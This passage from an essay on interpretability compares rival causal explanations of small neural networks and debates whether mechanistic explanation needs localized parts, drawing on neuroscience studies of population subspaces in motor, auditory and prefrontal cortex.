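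*s*₁ + *t*₁ > 0, *s*₀ + *t*₀ > 0, *s*₁ + *t*₀ < 0 and *s*₀ + *t*₁ < 0.

Adding the first two conditions shows that *s*₁ + *s*₀ + *t*₁ + *t*₀ is positive, and adding the last two shows that the same total is negative. So no weighted sum can compare the two relations, and the network must have compared them by the time it has computed the third layer. Yet the reversible map identifies both relations in that layer with nearly perfect IIA. It can do this only by comparing them itself when it converts the exchanged values back into activations.

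This standard also gives the right result for the circuit with *D*₁ and *D*₂, which fails because recovering whether the second pair matches requires comparing the two stored values, and the circuit's only remaining step copies one of them. Onion representations can pass, since a network that repeats its sequence correctly evidently has some nonlinear way to extract each symbol.

Allowing only linear maps is a rough substitute for asking which variables the rest of the network can extract. It works well when the next step is a weighted sum. Asking what the later layers can extract is a better standard, but it is harder to apply because a researcher has to understand those layers. It also rules out little in the early layers of a deep network, where the many remaining layers could extract almost anything. There, the researcher has to show that the later layers actually do extract the variable.

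### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a great many rival explanations without using rotations or recodings. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to search exhaustively for groups of neurons that act as logic gates.

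One of two searches started with a proposed algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables, using interchange interventions as the test. It covered only two algorithms and found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including some for each algorithm. The count excludes alignments that only repeat another over narrower ranges of activation.

The second search found 85 circuits, meaning portions of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. The next step was to work out which logic gate each neuron in a circuit could be computing. More than one gate often fits. For example, a neuron whose activation is the sum of the two inputs can have an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If we draw the line between "false" and "true" at 0.5, the neuron computes OR, and if we draw it at 1.5, it computes AND. On average, each circuit had about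 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, though not beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

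These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Explanations that differ only in location need not conflict, since a network can hold a value in one layer and pass it on to the next, or compute it twice. The OR and AND readings of a single neuron are also both true of it, and the open question is which one later neurons use. But the 159 alignments all passed interchange interventions, and they included two different algorithms for the same behaviour. Preferring the smallest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

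### One correct decomposition or several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network has only one correct explanation. They call it the model's "ur-explanation", an ideal account of the model's behaviour in terms of the internal structure it has learned. On their view, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. An explanation that gets the outputs right can still be unfaithful, because its stages must also correspond to the network's layers, and the activations it gives for each layer must be close to the real ones.

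This rules out an explanation that gets the right answers by different steps, but it is less helpful for choosing between descriptions of the same layer. In the ticket network, the two counts determine both neurons' activations exactly, and so do the price and the remainder *q*, so both descriptions are perfectly faithful by the test of matching activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require each stage to be "locatable" in a layer, but this doesn't distinguish the two descriptions because they share a layer.

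Williams and colleagues reject what they call the "One True Decomposition". One of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, which divides a layer's activity into more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings. A feature in a coarse division often splits into several in a finer one. Many researchers treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features, but Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level of mechanism. They favour explanatory pluralism, the view that different aims can call for different models, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

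Pluralism about levels is convincing, but it doesn't address the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail, so that differences in aim couldn't account for the disagreement. A pluralist can still say that several of these explanations are equally good for prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues take this option seriously and compare it with the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

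Some disagreements don't depend on anyone's aims, such as whether BERT's supposed entailment variable holds a judgment or a pair of words. A further experiment gave evidence for the pair of words. It seems best to accept several descriptions only if they agree on the effect of every intervention and on what information each step of the network uses. By that standard, the counts and the price are both acceptable descriptions of one layer, but the odd-or-even variable is a mistake.

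Requiring every variable to have its own neurons or its own stored value would exclude some bad candidates, such as odd and even numbers in the ticket network and the second pair's relation in the circuit that stores *D*₁ and *D*₂. But it would also exclude the counts of adults and children, and the symbols in an onion representation. It would not settle the choice in the XOR network either, where Méloux and colleagues assigned every variable to definite neurons and still found 159 perfect alignments. Even someone who accepts only neurons as parts needs to know which information in their activity the rest of the network uses.

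## Subspaces in the brain

Each neuron in a brain has a fixed physical location, so an injury or an electrode affects the cells at one spot and spares those elsewhere. An artificial neuron has a stable place only in the computational graph. Mechanists who require parts to have locations therefore have a stronger case in neuroscience than in machine learning. But neuroscientists now often describe their recordings in terms of subspaces, and philosophers have long argued about whether explanations of the brain need localized parts.

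### Explaining with the whole network

In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero present mechanists with a choice:

1. Localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation.
2. Systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both, unless one reads the two terms so loosely that they become trivial.
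3. So mechanists must either stretch their notion of explanation or accept that it has counterexamples.

Systems neuroscience studies how large groups of neurons or regions work together. In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston writes that Silberstein and Chemero's examples include cognitive capacities and disorders of connectivity such as schizophrenia and autism. Silberstein and Chemero think researchers explain these by the shape of the whole network and how its activity changes over time.

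Suppose six regions form a ring, each linked to its two neighbours. The shortest path between two regions averages 1.8 links. Adding a link between two opposite regions lowers the average to 1.67, although every region works as before. A researcher who explains a symptom by such a change isn't assigning an operation to any region. But the researcher had to divide the brain into regions before counting the links, and Burnston points out that critics like Silberstein and Chemero accept that the brain has parts in this sense. Mechanists have also always included organization in their explanations.

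The second premise is more plausible when a region's contribution depends so heavily on everything else that nobody can say what the region itself does. In a follow-up chapter, Silberstein emphasizes this dependence on context and on constraints from the whole system, and denies that the trouble comes only from describing the brain as a network. In *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, Burnston recounts an example that Silberstein and his co-authors use. When the temperature differs across a container of fluid, the fluid forms regular rolling units, which then constrain how each particle moves.

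### A variable that belongs to two fingers

David Kaplan rejects the second premise for explanations that use dynamics. He argues that equations for how a system changes over time are a way of describing mechanisms, not an alternative to them.

A well-known test case is a model that Haken, Kelso and Bunz published in 1985. People can wag their two index fingers in alternation at a slow pace, but as they speed up, the fingers suddenly start moving in step. The model has one variable, φ, which measures how far one finger lags behind the other in its cycle:

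dφ/d*t* = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ.

φ is 0 when the fingers move in step and π when they alternate. A small deviation ε from alternation changes at the rate (*a* − 4*b*)ε. If *a* and *b* are both 1, this rate is −3ε, so the deviation dies out. In the model, *b* falls relative to *a* as the fingers speed up. When *b* reaches 0.2, with *a* still at 1, the rate is +0.2ε, so the deviation grows and alternation breaks down. Moving in step remains stable at every speed because a small deviation from it changes at the rate −(*a* + 4*b*)ε.

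The lag is a relation between two fingers, so it has no location of its own. Kaplan doesn't object to that, but he argues that predicting the switch doesn't explain it, and that a dynamical model explains only to the extent that it describes something in the mechanism, such as the timing of its activities. He thus reinterprets the place requirement so that a variable needs no location, but researchers still have to identify the components whose behaviour it describes. By this standard, a neuroscientist could use a rotated coordinate to describe a population of neurons without calling the coordinate a component.

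### Splitting an agent from its surroundings

Zednik rejects the first premise in *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*. He regards decomposition and localization as two heuristics among many, so a scientist who abandons them may still be looking for a mechanism.

One of his examples is how the roundworm *C. elegans* finds the source of a chemical by sweeping its head from side to side. Biologists have mapped all 302 of its neurons but don't know how they produce this behaviour. Izquierdo and Lockery put artificial circuits into a simulated worm and used an evolutionary algorithm to select the ones that steered well, which gave them 77 circuits. The connections differed, but all 77 circuits turned the worm towards the source when the concentration rose and away when it fell. The researchers had found an operation before finding the neurons that perform it. Izquierdo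 and Beer then looked for those neurons by starting with 274 candidates and discarding the poorly connected ones. The few that remained fitted earlier experiments in which biologists had destroyed neurons in real worms.

Zednik's other main example comes closer to doing without localized parts. Randall Beer simulated an agent that learned, again by artificial evolution, to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Sixteen linked equations describe the system: 14 for the agent's neurons, one for its horizontal position and one for the object's height. The agent moves from side to side to scan the object, so its movements and its visual input affect each other. By Simon's standard, this system isn't even nearly decomposable. Beer nevertheless divided it into the agent's brain and the environment. To describe what the brain does, he calculated the speed the agent would eventually reach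 if its visual input stayed fixed. He could then predict which changes to the network would make the agent misclassify an object.

Zednik concludes that the limits of mechanistic explanation depend on the methods scientists have, not only on Simon's measure. His view is less strict than Kaplan's about where components must be located, since it accepts Beer's "environment" as a component even though that environment consists of the relative positions of agent and object. But Beer's division assigns 14 variables to one component and two to the other, with none in both, so it leaves open whether two components can share all their neurons.

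### One visual area, two kinds of information

Burnston thinks that mechanists would have nothing distinctive to defend if they gave up decomposition, and that Zednik has at least been tempted to give it up. Burnston would rather give up what he calls atomism, the idea that researchers should first determine what each part does by itself and then explain the whole from those fixed functions. He proposes replacing it with contextualism, which requires only that researchers can say what a part is doing in a given context, and that different parts change their functions across contexts in different ways.

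His leading example is MT, the visual area that neuroscientists long described as the brain's motion area. About 94 percent of MT neurons respond to both motion and depth, and their responses to the two are statistically independent. Neurons with similar depth preferences lie near each other, but this map of depth doesn't line up with the one for motion. Stimulating MT with small currents also changes monkeys' judgments of depth. If the same cells serve both functions, neuroscientists can't divide MT into a separate population for each, as they often do with areas that have two functions.

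This is the same arrangement as in the ticket network, but in living tissue. Burnston counts MT as one part with several functions. He opens his article by saying that biological systems have spatially distinguishable parts, so he keeps the place requirement and lets functions overlap within a place. That works well if context selects one function at a time. When an area carries motion and depth at once, under contextualism we can say that it does two things, but we don't get a separate part for each. A defender of subspaces would say that MT contains two parts, but Burnston's argument doesn't require that conclusion.

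He suggests that the brain could keep functions apart within one area by using rhythms in the combined electrical activity of a group of neurons. The same firing can have different effects depending on which rhythm it follows and at what point in the cycle, much as two telephone calls can share a wire. Canolty and colleagues (2012) recorded neurons in monkeys' motor cortex during two tasks, reaching with the arm and controlling a cursor through an electrode. A neuron's firing followed the background rhythm differently in each task, and each pattern recurred whenever the monkey returned to that task. In another study, people drove virtual passengers between shops. Memory-related areas synchronized at 1 to 4 cycles per second when participants later recalled which shops were close together, and at 7 to 10 when they recalled the order of their visits.

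Burnston acknowledges that most of this evidence is correlational, but he cites some interventions. Spellman and colleagues used light to disrupt synchrony between the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex in mice, which made the mice worse at storing memories. Polanía and colleagues used weak currents to desynchronize two areas of the human brain, which interfered with choices based on value. These experiments show that the rhythms matter, but they don't show that a particular rhythm carries a particular variable.

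Burnston argues, against Silberstein, that dependence on context is compatible with mechanism as long as researchers can find out how the brain recognizes a context and reorganizes itself accordingly. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, he accepts that parts of the brain have distinct locations but doubts that each part carries a distinct content.

### Which patterns a monkey can produce

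A neuroscientist can plot the joint activity of recorded neurons as a point in a space, as with a layer of an artificial network. Often the points stay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. This could be a convenient summary of the data or a fact about how the brain works.

Patrick Sadtler and colleagues (2014) tested this with a brain-computer interface, which turns neural activity into cursor movements. They recorded dozens of neural units at once in the motor cortex of two monkeys and found that the joint activity mostly stayed within ten dimensions. They then changed how activity moved the cursor. Some new mappings used the same ten dimensions but connected them to different movements. Others depended on patterns outside those dimensions.

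Suppose a monkey controls a cursor with two neurons that always rise and fall together, so their activity stays near the line *h*₁ = *h*₂, and the cursor's speed is *h*₁ + *h*₂. If the experimenter changes the speed to −(*h*₁ + *h*₂), the monkey can use its old activity patterns for the opposite movements. If the speed becomes *h*₁ − *h*₂, the monkey has to raise one neuron's activity without the other's, which it doesn't normally do.

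The monkeys adapted to mappings of the first kind within hours and did much worse with the second kind. Each neuron could still vary over its usual range, so explaining the difference requires mentioning the neurons' joint patterns, not just what each neuron can do individually. Matthew Golub and colleagues (2018) found that the monkeys learned the easier mappings by attaching existing patterns to new movements. Emily Oby and colleagues (2019) showed that monkeys developed new patterns after several days of practice, so the limit isn't permanent. In 2025 Oby and colleagues reported a further limit, on timing. Monkeys couldn't run through a natural sequence of patterns in reverse when challenged to do so.

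The experimenters built the link between neurons and cursor themselves, so they knew exactly which directions of activity affected the outcome. Few experiments on brains allow this, though an artificial network's output weights provide the same information. But the experimenters changed only how the activity moved the cursor and did not directly manipulate the activity. The results show that something restricts the patterns a monkey can produce in a few hours, but not whether the restriction comes from connections within motor cortex or from inputs to that area. They also don't show which of the ten dimensions the monkey's own muscles respond to.

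There is reason to expect that the muscles ignore some directions of activity in motor cortex, because motor cortex is active while a monkey prepares to reach but holds its arm still. Kaufman and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the changes in the neurons' activity cancel out on the way to the muscles. If a muscle responds to *h*₁ + *h*₂, then raising the activity of neuron 1 and lowering that of neuron 2 by the same amount doesn't change the muscle's response. The Transmitter's *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior* describes this as an early example of a common finding, that the same neurons can serve different functions through separate dimensions. Activity along a direction the muscles ignore can still affect what the same neurons do a moment later.

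### Memories at right angles to sounds

Alexandra Libby and Timothy Buschman (2021) asked how the brain remembers one sound while hearing another, given that the same neurons respond to both. They recorded from the auditory cortex of mice that were learning sequences of sounds just by hearing them. The population of neurons represented the current sound along one dimension and the remembered sound along a perpendicular one. Some neurons kept their preference for one sound over another as the sound passed into memory, while others switched to the opposite preference.

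One stable and one switching neuron are enough to turn a sensory direction into a perpendicular memory direction. In a simple example, sound A changes the activity of the stable and switching neurons by (1, 1), and sound B changes it by (−1, −1). After a sound ends, the switching neuron's response reverses, so the memory of A is (1, −1). If the mouse then hears B, the activity becomes (1, −1) + (−1, −1) = (0, −2). Half the sum is −1, so the current sound is B. Half the difference is still 1, so the memory of A is undisturbed even though the activity of both neurons has changed.

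Yang Xie and colleagues (2022) found a more elaborate arrangement in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. They imaged thousands of neurons while the monkeys remembered a sequence of locations and reproduced it after a delay. During the delay, the population's activity was approximately a sum of contributions, one for each position in the sequence, each in its own low-dimensional subspace. The subspace for the first item held the first location, whatever the others were, and the same description fitted sequences that the researchers hadn't used to find the subspaces. Large, overlapping groups of neurons carried the different subspaces, so the first and second items weren't stored in separate places.

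Both experiments are good evidence that brains use the arrangement that poses a problem for the place requirement, but neither team intervened on the activity. A successful decoder shows that information is available, but the rest of the brain might read it out along a different direction or not at all. Xie and colleagues' subspaces also helped to explain the monkeys' behaviour, which makes it more likely that the monkeys used them. But activity that merely accompanies the memory could have the same relation to behaviour.

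The method of analysis is another reason for caution. Humphries (2020) distinguishes a weak principle, that reducing the number of dimensions helps scientists make sense of recordings, from a strong one, that it reveals how neural circuits compute. He shows that seemingly harmless analytical choices can make either principle look true, and suggests that the brain follows both. The number of dimensions also depends on what the animal is doing. According to The Transmitter, activity in motor cortex has more dimensions across a wide range of movements than during simple reaching. In some recordings from mice, researchers needed nearly all the neurons to capture the responses to stimuli.

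### Pushing activity along a chosen direction

To show that a subspace plays a causal role, an experimenter has to shift activity within it and compare the result with that of an equally large shift outside it. Daniel O'Shea and colleagues (2022) came close to this test in a preprint on monkeys. They stimulated motor cortex with light or electric current during reaching and used a model to estimate how the population's activity had shifted. They concluded that stimulation altered motor cortex's output only to the extent that it shifted activity within the subspace occupied during ordinary reaching. A similar experiment in a language model would compare directions that affect later layers with directions that don't. But light and current affect many cells at once, so the conclusion about motor cortex depends on the accuracy of the model's estimates.

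Amit Vinograd and colleagues (2024) used a laser to stimulate selected neurons in the mouse hypothalamus. These neurons belonged to a group whose activity seemed to follow a line attractor, a line of states along which activity persists, while activity off the line soon returns to it. The two rooms separated by a curtain behave like this, because their average temperature stays constant while the difference between them fades. The researchers imaged and stimulated the neurons while the mice watched other mice fight. Pulses that pushed activity along the line added up, and the activity persisted afterwards. When pulses pushed activity off the line, it quickly returned.

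This is the most direct of these tests, because the same kind of intervention had different effects depending on its direction. But it is mainly evidence about the population's own later activity, and weaker evidence about whether moving activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive. It also isn't a clean case of shared neurons, because the researchers pushed activity along the line by stimulating the cells that contributed most to it, a method that works best when those cells contribute little to other dimensions.

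An exact counterpart to an interchange intervention would be much harder. In Xie and colleagues' task, the experimenter would replace the activity in the second item's subspace with activity from another trial. The monkey should then reproduce the second location from that trial and leave the other locations unchanged. In a language model, the experimenter can read a whole layer, overwrite it precisely and rerun the same input. In a brain, the experimenter can record only a sample of the cells, can't repeat a trial exactly and would have to raise the activity of some neurons and lower that of others by the right amounts. Even a successful intervention could work through a normally inactive pathway, as Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2, and neuroscientists rarely know enough about the downstream connections to rule this out.

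### Circuits or spaces

David Barack and John Krakauer (2021) think that neuroscientists have been working with two ideas of what explains cognition. On the Sherringtonian view, which they name after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, specific neurons operate on signals and pass them to one another, so an explanation is a circuit diagram that specifies what each node does. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, cognition consists of movements within spaces of population activity, or transformations from one space to another, and which neurons are involved and how they connect is secondary. Barack and Krakauer argue that only the Hopfieldian view can explain cognition.

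The two views can describe the same recordings. Langdon (2025), in *Embedding dimension of neural manifolds and the structure of mixed selectivity*, contrasts two ways of plotting them. If each neuron is an axis and each condition of the experiment is a point, the points often lie on a surface with few dimensions. If each condition is an axis and each neuron is a point, the points can form clusters, which suggest distinct types of neuron. A small made-up example shows that the first plot doesn't settle what one would see in the second:

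| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A, neurons 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Population A, neurons 3 and 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Population B, neuron 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Population B, neuron 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Population B, neuron 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Population B, neuron 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In both populations, the pattern for condition 3 is the sum of the other two, so the three patterns lie in a plane. Population A has two types of neuron, each contributing to only one dimension, whereas neurons 3 and 4 in population B contribute to both. Finding a low-dimensional subspace therefore does not establish whether its dimensions are located in separate neurons.

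The Hopfieldian view doesn't assign separate places to the things that explain cognition, but a population still lies somewhere in the brain, which is all that containment requires. In *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints*, Weiskopf (2020) accepts that cognitive systems map onto overlapping networks that often don't behave like standard mechanisms, but he thinks that cognitive and neural models can both describe something real without matching part for part.

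Sadtler and colleagues' results support Barack and Krakauer, since only joint patterns of activity can explain the monkeys' difficulty. The claim that connections are secondary is harder to accept, because Vinograd and colleagues found that the line attractor was more stable in mice whose contributing neurons had more functional connections with one another. A neuroscientist therefore has to examine the circuit to explain why activity persists along that line in one mouse and fades in another.
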